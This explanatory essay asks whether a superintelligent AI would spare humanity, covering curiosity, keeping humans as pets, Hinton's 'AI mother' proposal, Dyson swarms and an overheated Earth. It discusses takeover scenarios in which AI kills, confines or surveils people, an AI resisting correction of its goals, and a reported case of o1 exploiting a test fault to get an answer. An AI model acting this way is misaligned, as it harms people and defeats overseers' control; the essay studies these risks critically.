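An AI might not be curious. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that chess programs win without feeling any drive to win, and they expect a superintelligence could likewise learn about the world without feeling curious. It would still have a practical reason to study humans while we could surprise or threaten it, but not once it could predict us well enough.

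### If the AI values variety

The symmetry example works best against an AI that maximises one quantity, because such an AI will put all its resources into whatever produces the most of it. Musk has a different goal in mind, since he told Patel that understanding the universe takes "scope" as well as scale, meaning different types of intelligence and not just more of the same type.

An AI that values variety might keep humans around. Suppose it has a million units of resources, and the value it gets from each kind of thing is the square root of the resources it spends on that kind. If it spends everything on one kind of robot, it gets 1,000. If it spends half on robots and half on humans, it gets about 707 from each, or 1,414 in total, so it would prefer to give humans half of its resources.

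But Patel pointed out that an AI could make a million kinds of robot. If it found each kind as interesting as humanity, our share would fall from half a million units to about one. If we needed 1,000 units to survive, the AI could get a value of only about 32 from keeping us, compared with 1,000 from giving one unit to each of 1,000 kinds of robot.

The result would change again if the AI had a trillion units but could think of only a million interesting kinds of thing. Each kind would get a million units, far more than humans would need. So a love of variety protects humans if the AI runs out of interesting ideas before it runs out of resources. A superintelligence would presumably have many ideas, but the universe also has many resources, and I don't know which would run out first.

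Musk is right that killing us would yield little material, since all human bodies together weigh less than a trillionth as much as Mars. But the land and energy that keep us alive would be worth much more to an AI than our atoms.

### Clues that only real history can supply

Humanity is the only technological civilisation we know of, and although an AI could invent new robots, it couldn't invent what really happened on Earth. An AI that expected to meet aliens might badly want to know how intelligent life arises and what it tends to do, even if it cared only about its own survival. Simulations wouldn't fully replace the evidence humanity provides, because they can only work out the consequences of their assumptions, which real people might show to be wrong.

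I find this the best reason to think that an AI would value something specifically human. However, most of the evidence about how intelligent life arises is about the past, and the AI could find it in fossils, ruins, archives and DNA. That gives it a reason to study Earth carefully before destroying anything, but not to keep people alive afterwards. Humanity also remains a single example however long the AI studies it. The AI could learn about intelligence from apes, crows and octopuses too, or from its own origins, or by starting new life on other planets and watching what happened. For the AI to keep us alive for study, studying us would have to be a better use of resources than these other studies, not just informative.

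Musk's argument is mostly about humanity's future, which is harder to replace than our past because an AI can't record it in advance. A million simulated futures might teach an AI more than one real one about how civilisations usually develop, but to find out what we in particular will do, it would have to let us do it. Football fans want to see the real match in the same way, and wouldn't accept a thousand simulations instead. But an AI that wanted to understand the universe wouldn't necessarily care this much about what actually happens to us.

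### How many people would a study need?

Even an AI that wanted to study living humans might not want eight billion of them. Most of what a researcher can learn from a population comes from a fairly small sample:

| People in the study | Margin of error for a yes-or-no question | Rarest trait that would probably appear |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 percentage points | 1 person in about 330 |
| 1 million | 0.1 points | 1 in about 330,000 |
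| 8 billion | 0.001 points | 1 in about 2.7 billion |

The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so increasing the sample 8,000-fold, from a million people to eight billion, makes the answer only about 90 times more precise. The last column, which gives the rarest trait with a 95% chance of appearing at least once, offers a stronger reason to keep a large population. An AI interested in one-in-a-billion geniuses would need billions of people to find them, unless it could work out which genes and upbringing produce them and create some itself.

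The AI would also need to keep enough people for them to go on having healthy children. A rough rule in conservation biology is that about 500 breeding individuals can preserve most of a species' genetic variety over the long term. A few thousand people might therefore be enough, and fewer if the AI stored embryos or edited genes. If it kept only 5,000 people, a person alive today would have about one chance in 1.6 million of being among them.

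Studying wars, markets or religions would take more people than that, perhaps many millions. But a researcher who wants to know what causes wars needs to compare many societies, so the AI might prefer a thousand small, separate populations, set up in different ways, to the world we have.

A species can be worth studying without its members being safe. Scientists find the smallpox virus very interesting, but people wiped it out everywhere except in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, which keep samples for research. Smallpox was a threat to us, however, so we had a stronger reason to get rid of it than an AI might have to get rid of humans.

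It's also unclear how long a study would last. Musk wants the AI to see humanity "grow and prosper", which could take millions of years. Alexander suspects that after a thousand years of watching humans flourish, the AI might find intelligent lizard-people more interesting.

### The conditions of the study

An AI could be curious about humans without treating them well. Alexander notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies usually fare badly. An AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and prod them to see how they react.

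Even an AI that wanted to observe us without interfering could be cruel. From 1932 to 1972, US government doctors in Alabama studied the course of untreated syphilis in about 400 Black men. Penicillin became the standard treatment in the 1940s, but the doctors kept it from the men because curing them would have ended the study. An AI that wanted to see how humans develop on their own might similarly refuse to cure our diseases or stop our wars.

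The chimpanzees in Musk's comparison have had mixed luck too. Some live in reserves, but their total number has probably fallen from a million or more in 1900 to a few hundred thousand. Researchers locked others in laboratories and deliberately infected them with hepatitis and HIV. The US National Institutes of Health decided in 2015 to stop supporting such research, after an expert panel had found most of it unnecessary. Its remaining chimpanzees were no longer much use to science, but the agency planned to send them to sanctuaries. It did this because people cared what happened to them, not because of the curiosity that had put them in laboratories.

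### Would a recording do?

An AI might not need living people if it had good enough records of them. But our experience suggests that records leave out a lot. Museums have stuffed passenger pigeons, and scientists have sequenced the birds' DNA, but nobody can now watch a flock of a billion. A linguist with a dictionary of a dead language can't ask a speaker whether a new sentence sounds right.

But a superintelligence might be able to record far more than a dictionary does. If it could scan a brain in enough detail to simulate it, it could ask the simulation new questions. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain. If that were enough for a simulation, a computer capable of 10³⁰ operations per second could simulate all eight billion people with less than 1% of its power. The superintelligence could also rerun the same year with one thing changed, which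 nobody can do with real people.

Nobody knows whether such simulations would be accurate, or whether the simulated people would be conscious. An AI that cared only about information would need to know only whether the simulations were accurate. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, get rid of the originals, run many crude simulations and a few detailed ones, then lose interest and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

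His prediction assumes that the AI trusts its scans. A cautious AI might keep some people alive in case it had missed something, but it would need only enough to check its records.

### Humans as relics

An AI might also want to preserve humans as part of its own history, as people preserve old buildings. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this very unlikely, and don't think we should welcome it, because the AI might keep our brains in something like amber, or store a file describing how our atoms were arranged. It might occasionally run copies of us in a controlled setting, or sell the records to aliens.

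The life of Ishi, the last known member of the Yahi people of California, shows that this kind of interest sometimes does little for the people being studied. Settlers had killed most of the Yahi by the time he came out of the hills in 1911. Anthropologists were fascinated by him, but their interest came too late to help the rest of his people. They gave him a home in their museum in San Francisco, where he showed visitors how to make arrowheads, and some of the anthropologists became his friends. When he died of tuberculosis five years later, doctors removed his brain during an autopsy that one of those friends had tried to prevent, and the brain went to the Smithsonian Institution.

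Optimists and pessimists could agree that keeping humans as relics would not amount to real survival. Musk hopes that humanity will expand into space, which a few people in a museum or a file on a disk would not do. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to live freely and happily, and a file can't do that either. Some philosophers think that an accurate running copy of your mind would be you, so they might count a good simulated life as real survival. But a file that nobody runs has no experiences, though whoever had it could choose to use it to bring people back.

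## Would AIs keep humans as pets or honour them as parents?

An AI that was fond of humans would have a better reason to keep them alive and comfortable than one that only wanted to study them. People feed cats and dogs that do no work, and many look after elderly parents who can no longer help them. Perhaps a superintelligence would keep humans as pets, or feel grateful to them for creating it.

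### Who said we would be pets?

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a half-joking letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the world and that man would be to them "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought people would probably be better off, because the machines would need them for fuel, repairs and building new machines. But he noticed that people were eager to build machines that could reproduce by themselves, which would end that need. He ended by demanding "war to the death" against every machine.

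The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky also meant the comparison as a warning. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in Life magazine, quotes him as saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back, and then adding, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Musk gave a similar warning in March 2015, in StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, saying that superintelligence might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons and that we would be like a pet Labrador "if we're lucky".

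Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, is often quoted as imagining that we will be to robots what dogs are to humans, and adding that he is "rooting for the machines". TechRadar presents the quotation as a warning, but it joins two separate answers from the original interview, *Profile of Claude Shannon* (Liversidge, 1987). Shannon said he was rooting for machines when Liversidge asked whether strong chess computers depressed him. He mentioned dogs later, after saying that he could easily imagine being friends with a robot. The dog comparison was a prediction about ability, and he didn't say whether he found it comforting or alarming.

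Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, did mean to comfort people, but only after he changed his mind. In 2015 he called the future "scary and very bad for people" and wondered whether we would be gods, family pets or ants that get stepped on, according to Cult of Mac. By June he was telling a conference in Texas that robots would be smart enough to know they had to preserve nature, including humans, and would help us because we were the "gods originally", Snyder (2015) reports in *Apple’s co-founder*. "We want to be the family pet", he said, according to ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*, and he had started giving his dog steak and chicken every night.

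Wozniak's argument from nature is weak. People have turned much of the world's forest and grassland into farms, even though they depend on nature and many love it. A superintelligence might not depend on nature at all.

### Why people keep pets

People who looked after their babies left more descendants, so humans evolved a strong urge to nurture. In 1943 the zoologist Konrad Lorenz suggested that features such as large eyes and a round face trigger this urge. Puppies and kittens have these features too, so they benefit from an urge that evolved to protect human babies. Pets also provide company, and some catch mice or guard the house. Greater intelligence does not by itself produce any of these reasons for keeping a pet. To want humans as pets, a superintelligence would need some urge of its own that humans happened to trigger.

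Training might give an AI affection for humans. Language models learn from writing full of affection for children and animals, and developers reward them for being helpful and kind. In this way an AI is more like the dog than the owner, because people also bred dogs to be friendly. In an experiment that began in Siberia in 1959, Dmitry Belyaev and his colleagues bred the tamest foxes in each generation. Within about six generations, some of the foxes were wagging their tails and whimpering for attention. So selecting for friendly behaviour can produce what looks like real affection.

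However, foxes already form bonds with their mothers and littermates, and Belyaev could build on that. Nobody knows whether a language model has anything similar, or has only learned to act as if it were fond of people. Belyaev's foxes were also never able to take control from their keepers, as an advanced AI might be.

Even an AI with a real urge to nurture might nurture something other than humans. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest, because the chick's calls and wide red mouth trigger the urge to feed it. A superintelligence wouldn't mistake something else for a human, but it might not care about the difference. People know that a puppy isn't a baby and love it anyway. An AI that loved to help anything that asked might build billions of simple programs that only ask for help, since they would use fewer resources than we do.

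### What being kept has meant for animals

Dogs have done far better than wolves in numbers, with hundreds of millions of dogs alive compared with perhaps a quarter of a million wolves. But most dogs roam freely rather than live as pampered pets, and people have greatly changed the ones they keep. Pugs and bulldogs struggle to breathe because people like flat faces, and vets deliver most bulldog puppies by caesarean. Owners decide whether a dog may breed, and often when it dies. An owner may do all this and still love the dog, and many vets recommend neutering as part of responsible ownership.

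In the StarTalk conversation, Musk and his hosts also discussed machines that keep the docile humans, get rid of the violent ones and breed from the rest. This could work quickly. Breeders use the formula

*change per generation = heritability × how far the chosen parents exceed the average*

Suppose an AI lets only the most docile fifth of people have children, and that docility has a heritability of 0.3. The top fifth of a bell-shaped distribution averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so each generation would be about 0.42 standard deviations more docile than the last. After five generations, or roughly 150 years, the average person would be more docile than about 98% of people today. The heritability is a guess and the change would eventually slow, but an AI that could edit genes wouldn't have to wait generations.

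Farm animals have fared worse, because farmers mostly want one thing from each of them. The wild ancestor of the chicken lays perhaps a dozen eggs a year, while a modern hen lays about 300. On the same feed, meat chickens of a 2005 breed weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as those of a 1957 breed. Yudkowsky and Soares mention birds with breasts so large that they can't walk. They point out that even farmers who are friendlier with their cattle don't let them choose their mates. If companies learn to make beef cheaply without cows, there will be far fewer cows.

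Owners value these animals for a trait, but they value a beloved pet for itself. The difference shows when the trait is missing. A farm usually sends a hen to slaughter when she starts laying fewer eggs, and hatcheries kill billions of male chicks a year because they will never lay any. A family with an old dog that no longer plays will often pay its vet bills, and wouldn't swap it for a younger one. People who campaign for better conditions for hens also care about the hens themselves, since wanting cheap eggs would give them no reason to campaign.

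The two kinds of value can mix. Someone may choose a pug for its face and come to love it for itself, but breeders will still produce more flat-faced pugs. An AI could love every human it kept and still redesign the next generation to suit its tastes.

### Would an AI be a grateful child?

Wozniak's remark about gods suggests a different hope, that AIs will honour us as their makers. In *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this quite unlikely. Nearly all mammals and birds look after their offspring, but the offspring rarely look after their parents later, and even among primates not all do.

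Yudkowsky and Soares attribute humans' care for their parents to an unusual set of conditions. Large brains gave our ancestors a long childhood, so parents invested a great deal in each child. Living in groups helped our ancestors hunt, fend off predators and learn to use tools. Older children could look after younger ones, and grandparents could pass on vital knowledge. Someone who kept a parent alive was therefore often helping their own siblings or children survive. Cultures that encouraged such care also had an advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares expect none of these conditions to hold for AI.

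This resembles LeCun's argument that AI won't want power because it didn't evolve to, and it has the same gap, since training might produce care for parents even if evolution rarely does. But an AI could seek power without having an instinct for it, because power helps with almost any goal. Looking after helpless parents helps with very few goals, so an AI would probably have to value it for its own sake.

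An AI could learn from people to honour humans as its parents, since duty to parents runs through human writing from the Ten Commandments to Confucius. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI's preferences would be related to ours only in strange and complicated ways. They give the example of evolution, which "trained" humans to have as many surviving descendants as possible, but left us caring about things that used to go along with having descendants, such as sex. An AI that had learned to love its parents might end up with a similarly distorted form of that love. It might keep people alive against their will, or stop them from having children and make the last generation comfortable while it took the rest of the universe.

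It is also unclear whom the AI would regard as its parents. If these were only the few thousand people who built it, the analogy would give it no reason to honour anyone else.

### Hinton's AI mother

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed making AI the mother instead, by having developers give it something like a maternal instinct. Hinton, who has won a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, expects any intelligent agent to try to stay alive and gain control, so he doesn't think humans can keep AI safe by dominating it. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes him as saying that a mother and her baby are "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

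Hinton was setting a goal for researchers, rather than predicting that AI will turn out this way. He admitted he didn't know how to do it technically, Entrepreneur reports, and in June he had put the chance of AI wiping out humans at 10% to 20%. He was still promoting the idea in 2026. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him saying we need "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother".

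Hinton's proposal to give AI a maternal instinct has an advantage over rules and off switches, because the AI wouldn't want to escape from it. A mother wouldn't take a pill that stopped her caring about her baby, because she cares now and can see what would happen to the baby. Hinton expects most AI mothers to keep their instinct for the same reason. An AI's tendency to protect its goals from change, which usually worries safety researchers, would help us here.

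If developers made the maternal instinct slightly wrong, the AI might resist their attempts to correct it, and they would be unable to replace the AI.

LeCun welcomed the proposal as a simplified version of his own plan to build obedience to humans and empathy for them into an AI's objectives. But obedience and maternal care can conflict, since a good mother won't let a toddler drink bleach even if the child wants to. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

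A baby controls its mother only in a limited sense, since it can get her out of bed at three in the morning but she decides where it lives and what it eats. Mothers also tend to put their own children first, so an AI modelled on them might harm other people for the sake of its own users. And maternal care can fail, as when a stressed hamster eats her young. A caring AI can still be a reasonable goal, but developers would need to build something more reliable and more impartial than maternal instinct.

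### The humans who served ants

An AI might sincerely want to help us and still do it badly, if it understood far more than we do. Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines that ants had somehow made humans serve their interests, as the ants themselves understand those interests. He assumes that this has worked, and presents seven short memoirs by the humans:

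| What the humans do | What happens to the ants |
|---|---|
| Only tasks the ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | A disease kills many colonies, and the humans know nothing about disease |
| Whatever gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters near a colony | The humans farm anteaters and release them beside the ants |
| Study the world in their spare time, but help only in the old ways | The humans identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
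| Give the ants information, but never intervene | The humans can point out food, but can't explain infection |
| Act on what they learn, but only in ways the ants would recognise | The humans lead infected ants away, but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
| Anything that leaves the ants' way of life unchanged | The humans colonise other planets to protect the ants, who never leave Earth |
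| Whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans do | A council sends some ants off at nearly the speed of light, so that they can see the future of other colonies |

In most of these stories, the limits that keep the humans predictable also stop them from saving the ants. With fewer limits, the humans can do much more, but the ants can't tell whether the humans' actions are good for them. They couldn't understand what an anteater farm is. In the last story, the humans disagree about what ants would want from space travel. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that understood space travel would be a very different creature.

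In Conitzer's analogy, the humans are supposed to follow the ants' wishes rather than their own idea of what is good for ants, so the ants are unlike pets or babies. A mother is freer to use her own judgment, and can have her baby vaccinated even though it cries. An AI with that freedom could cure diseases we had never heard of, but we would have to trust its judgment about what was good for us.

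Unlike ants, humans can also understand what a plan will probably do without knowing how it works. A patient who knows no chemistry can understand that a drug will probably cure them, and can see later whether it did. A superintelligence could explain many of its plans to us in the same way. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI won't get too far ahead for us to follow, but sees no good reason to be confident of this. He accepts that some of the outcomes he describes might be "not that bad", and that we might settle for them. For example, the ants who stay on Earth have guardians who watch for new diseases and are learning to deal with meteorites and volcanoes.

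### Is a well-kept pet safe?

Someone who cares mainly about survival and comfort could accept being an AI's pet. A well-kept dog has food, shelter and medical care, which many people still lack, and a parent whose child is dying of malaria might gladly accept the same arrangement. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, superintelligent Minds run a rich and peaceful society while humans do as they please. Many readers would love to live there, even though the humans are arguably pets. People already live under powers they can't control, and religious believers often find comfort in the idea of a wiser being who looks after them.

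The opposite answer is that a pet is safe only as long as its owner wishes it well. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master still isn't free, because the master could interfere at any time. Humans under a kind superintelligence would be in the same position and could do nothing if it changed its mind or a less kind AI replaced it. Musk told StarTalk that care could also go wrong if an AI were instructed to maximise human happiness, because it might capture everyone and inject dopamine and serotonin into their brains.

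In October 2025, Wozniak and Hinton signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, according to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI*. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reports that the signatories' concerns included the loss of freedom, dignity and human control. These concerns also apply to being kept as a pet, since even a well-fed pet has little freedom or control.

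The two sides might agree more easily about an AI that behaved like a good parent. Parents decide for a small child, but they let it make more of its own decisions as it grows up, and eventually it can leave. People in the Culture novels can leave too. An AI that helped humans understand more and let them refuse its help would give them much more than a pet has, though they would still rely on it to keep letting them refuse.

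## Would AIs leave Earth alone?

An AI that felt no affection for humans might still do them no harm if it lived somewhere else. The argument goes like this:

1. AIs will want energy and matter.
2. Nearly all the energy and matter within reach is in space.
3. Machines can live in space more easily than people can.
4. So AIs will go there and leave Earth in peace.

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. Machines don't need air, and solar panels work better where there are no clouds or nights.

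Schmidhuber expects AIs to find us interesting, but he also expects them to leave Earth. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) quotes him as saying that "most of the resources are not in our thin film of biosphere". He thinks AIs will spread throughout the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. In a passage quoted by Elon University, the writer Charles Platt predicted that robots would move some of their operations to the asteroid belt, which has plenty of minerals and no rules about pollution, noise or safety. Mindplex's *Cosmists and Terrans in space* predicts that "most artilects" (artificial intellects) will move to the stars and leave the solar system to humans.

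The chemist Ugo Bardi gives a more detailed version in *The Limits to AIs*, an essay he wrote with Anthropic's Claude. He notes that a solar panel in space, at Earth's distance from the Sun, receives 1,360 watts per square metre all the time, while the best sites on the ground average about 200. On Earth, AIs would prefer deserts, whereas people do best in forests, river valleys and deltas, where clouds make solar power less efficient. Bardi therefore expects a boundary like the treeline on a mountain, with AIs on one side and people on the other.

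Even in Bardi's version, people lose a lot. He expects AIs to keep some of the sunny regions near the equator and to mine whatever minerals we have left. A smaller human population might have to go back to farming and salvage metal from the ruins of our cities. He also thinks AIs will be merciful, which would protect people wherever the AIs lived.

The last step of the argument doesn't follow from the others. Many Europeans moved to America, but Europeans didn't give up Europe. An AI could likewise use both the asteroids and Earth.

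### The price of sunlight

In the same MIRI post where he discusses trade, Yudkowsky says this reassurance is common among "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. He replies that if AIs surrounded the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a vast set of collectors that captures most of its light, Earth would go dark unless they left a gap.

A gap would cost them very little. If Earth has radius *R* and is at distance *d* from the Sun, it catches the light that falls on a disc of area π*R*², out of a sphere of area 4π*d*². Its share is

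*πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)²*

Earth has a radius of about 6,400 km and is about 150 million km from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. The same share of $100,000 is less than a hundredth of a cent.

Yudkowsky compares asking for this sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury company LVMH, for $77 of his $170 billion. Being able to afford it easily doesn't give Arnault a reason to pay. His fortune would cover about 2.2 billion such payments, and there are far more possible causes than that. An AI that didn't care about Earth would similarly prefer slightly more energy for its own goals.

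Arnault does give money away. His family and company pledged €200 million towards rebuilding Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire. Yudkowsky accepts that rich people pay for things they care about, and says that the caring explains such spending almost entirely. An AI that cared about us could keep us alive even if the solar system were much smaller. He calculates that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

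Since an AI would give up little by sparing people, even a weak reason to do so might be enough. It might have such a reason if it were slightly kind, or if people could trade it something it couldn't get on better terms elsewhere.

### Earth is a moving target

The share is one part in 2.2 billion if the gap follows Earth around the Sun. If the gap instead stayed open along Earth's whole orbit, it would be a ring as wide as Earth and would take up *R* ÷ *d* of the sphere, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. This is about 100,000 times more than the moving gap, and would raise Arnault's bill from $77 to about $7 million.

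A swarm close to the Sun would have to leave a wider ring open, because the Sun isn't a single point of light. At Mercury's distance, the swarm would have to leave about 0.7% of its area open for Earth to see the whole Sun all year. But a second set of collectors beyond Earth's orbit could catch most of the light that came through the ring and missed Earth, or the inner collectors could move aside whenever they were about to block Earth's light. Either method could bring the AI's loss of light back down towards one part in 2.2 billion, though it would require extra equipment.

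The AI would also have to keep the gap clear, because collectors can break down or drift. If it lost interest in Earth, it could block Earth's sunlight without deciding to.

### How a Dyson swarm would grow

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how to build a Dyson swarm by taking Mercury apart. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They use the power to dig up rock and metal and launch them into space, where other machines turn them into large, thin mirrors that focus sunlight on power stations. The stations send energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the digging.

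Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured sunlight becomes useful energy, that a tenth of that energy goes into launching material, and that half of Mercury's material is usable. On these assumptions, a square kilometre of collectors near Mercury would gather enough energy in five years to launch the material for several hundred more. Turning the material into collectors and putting them in orbit takes another five years. Even with this delay, they calculate that Mercury would be dismantled in about 31 years, most of it in the last four.

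Earth would stay bright for most of that time. If the swarm's area tripled every year, it would block only about 1% of Earth's sunlight four years before it was complete, 11% two years before, and 33% one year before. The collectors would give off heat as infrared radiation, some of which would reach Earth and might keep it from freezing. But crops can't grow on infrared, so without a gap in the swarm or another source of light, most people would starve.

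Nobody knows how fast AIs could do this. According to sources collected by the science channel Kurzgesagt, the collectors would have to double about 60 times to surround the Sun. That would take five years if they doubled every month, and 60 years if they doubled every year. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but hardly at all about how long it would need to build particular technologies such as a Dyson swarm.

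AIs might eventually want the Sun itself as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* argues that they will probably turn most of its mass into computers, fuel and other machinery within 10,000 years, because it contains the vast majority of the matter within four light years. A gap in the swarm wouldn't help people once the Sun had been dismantled. The AIs could still light Earth with lamps, using a tiny fraction of their power, but again they would need a reason to do it.

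### Why Earth would come first

People may be in danger long before anyone surrounds the Sun. An AI would start on Earth, which already has mines, power stations, chip factories and robots. Earth's metals are also unusually easy to mine, because geological processes have concentrated them in deposits. Escaping Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules per kilogram, compared with 9 for Mercury's and 3 for the Moon's, but an AI would not need to launch metal that it used to build factories here.

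The history of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, shows that where newcomers settle can matter a great deal. In 1858 the British founded a prison settlement on land belonging to the Great Andamanese, who then numbered several thousand. By 1961, disease and violence had reduced them to 19 people. The Sentinelese lived on a small island nearby that the British had little use for, and they are still there. Indian law now forbids outsiders to visit them. People who hope that AIs will leave us alone assume that we would be like the Sentinelese, but at first we would be more like the Great Andamanese, because AIs would start out where we live.

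How long an AI stayed on Earth would depend partly on how small a self-sufficient factory can be. If a 10,000-tonne factory could land on Mercury and build everything else there, the AI would need very little from Earth. Lifting 10,000 tonnes out of Earth's gravity takes as much energy as humanity uses in about 30 seconds, or ten minutes if rockets waste 95% of their energy. But today's chip industry is spread around the world, and nobody has built anything like a factory that can copy itself from raw rock. An AI that couldn't shrink that industry might have to expand it on Earth for years before it could leave.

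This expansion could be fast. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year without further breakthroughs. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages, in which AIs first direct human workers, then run robot factories, and finally build with very small machines. It suggests that the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks.

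### An overheated planet

Almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Humans use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, while Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, or 6,000 times as much. If energy use doubled 12 or 13 times, industry would heat the planet as much as the Sun does.

Earth would become dangerous sooner than that. A planet's temperature rises roughly with the fourth root of the heat it has to get rid of, which gives these figures:

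| Doublings of today's energy use | Industry's heat, compared with absorbed sunlight | Direct warming |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | under 1°C |
| 8 | 4% | 3°C |
| 10 | 17% | about 11°C |
| 12–13 | about 100% | about 50°C |

These figures leave out melting ice, extra water vapour and other effects that would probably add to the warming. If energy use doubled every year, Earth would go from slightly warmer to barely habitable in about four years. It could become too hot for people decades before a Dyson swarm blocked its sunlight.

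How much an AI's energy use would heat Earth depends on the source. Solar panels on the ground add little heat, because most of the sunlight they use would have warmed Earth anyway. An AI that relied on them would run out of land instead, and would then compete with farmers. Nuclear power, or solar power beamed from space, would add new heat.

Waste heat also gives the AI a reason to leave. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* points out that an economy producing this much heat would come under pressure to move off the planet. In space, an AI could keep adding radiators as it grew, which it couldn't do indefinitely on Earth. But it might not move in time to save us. Many computer chips work at 80°C, while a few hours of humid heat at 35°C can kill a healthy person, so machines could stay long after Earth became too hot for humans.

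In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. But an AI could keep people alive without leaving Earth alone. Greenblatt points out that it might boil the oceans and keep humans in a shelter, which would take fewer resources than preserving the planet.

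Several AIs might find it harder to hold back than a single AI would. If one moved its factories into space early to keep Earth cool, another could stay on Earth and grow faster. Binder argues in Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth* that competition makes this kind of restraint unstable. AIs could agree on a limit for the heat they produce, as countries have tried to do for carbon emissions, but they would need a reason to set it at a level that people could survive.

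### Humans could build another AI

If an AI left Earth, the people who remained could build a rival to compete with it for the rest of the universe. This would give the AI a reason to stop them, even if it had no use for Earth.

Yudkowsky uses the same fact against the hope that AIs will turn out to be unambitious. Suppose OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and never bothered anyone. OpenAI would call it a failure and build a new one, so a few unambitious AIs wouldn't protect us from ambitious ones. Even a lazy AI might build an ambitious one to do its work. Yudkowsky also points out that AIs are already persistent. In a 2024 test, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a piece of software that had failed to start because of a fault in the test. It found another fault, used it to start a new copy of the software, and made that copy output the answer.

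An AI far ahead of us could prevent a rival without killing anyone. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so it could close them and watch for attempts to build new ones. It could also watch every person. If that took 10 kilowatts each, watching eight billion people would use 8 × 10¹³ watts. This is about a five-trillionth of the Sun's output, a negligible share of the power available to an AI with a Dyson swarm.

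A newly escaped AI would be in a different position, because the same 8 × 10¹³ watts is four times as much power as humanity uses today. It might also be unsure of winning. Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to be more likely to kill large numbers of people during a takeover, because it would have more trouble taking control without killing them. The danger from this motive may therefore be greatest when the AI is only slightly stronger than we are.

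Victors have treated disarmed enemies in very different ways. After 1945 the Allies disbanded Japan's armed forces, occupied the country for several years and helped it rebuild. In 149 BC the Romans made Carthage hand over its weapons but still feared that the city would recover, so they besieged it, destroyed it three years later and sold the survivors into slavery. They were strong enough to keep watch on a disarmed Carthage instead, so a stronger side that can prevent a threat peacefully won't necessarily choose to.

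If the AI chose to watch us, it wouldn't be leaving us alone. It would have to stop people from building advanced chips or training powerful models for as long as a rival AI could matter, so people would lose control of an important part of their future. They might still run their own towns, farms and schools, and many people who fear AI might welcome a permanent ban on building more of it.

The threat from a rival would also shrink as the first AI grew. If both doubled their industry every year and the rival started 20 years later, the rival would stay about a million times smaller. With that lead, the first AI might not bother with guards, although it would have to be confident that the rival couldn't find a faster way to grow.

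### An AI in a hurry

An AI has a reason to set off quickly, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about four billion galaxies if they left now. Each year of delay shortens their range by roughly one light year out of 13 billion. The volume they can reach shrinks by about three times that fraction, so an AI that waited a year would lose the chance to reach about one galaxy.

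An AI in a hurry to expand into space might take what it needed and leave, without spending time on a war with humans. But the same hurry could lead it to use up Earth. In *Transcript Yudkowsky on Bankless follow up Q and A*, the podcaster Ryan Sean Adams asks why an AI couldn't just blast off and ignore us. Yudkowsky answers that it could if it wanted to, but that it could colonise the universe slightly earlier by first consuming all the readily available energy on Earth's surface. A reader of the transcript replied that getting away fast might matter more to the AI, and that trying to process Earth might be too risky.

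An AI that already had a large industry in space would gain almost nothing by burning Earth's plants, animals and microbes for energy. Burning all of them would release about 2 × 10²² joules, which is about as much energy as Earth absorbs from the Sun in two days. A completed Dyson swarm would collect that much in a fraction of a millisecond. But an AI that had only humanity's present energy supply would find burning them very tempting, because they would provide as much energy as that supply does in 30 years.

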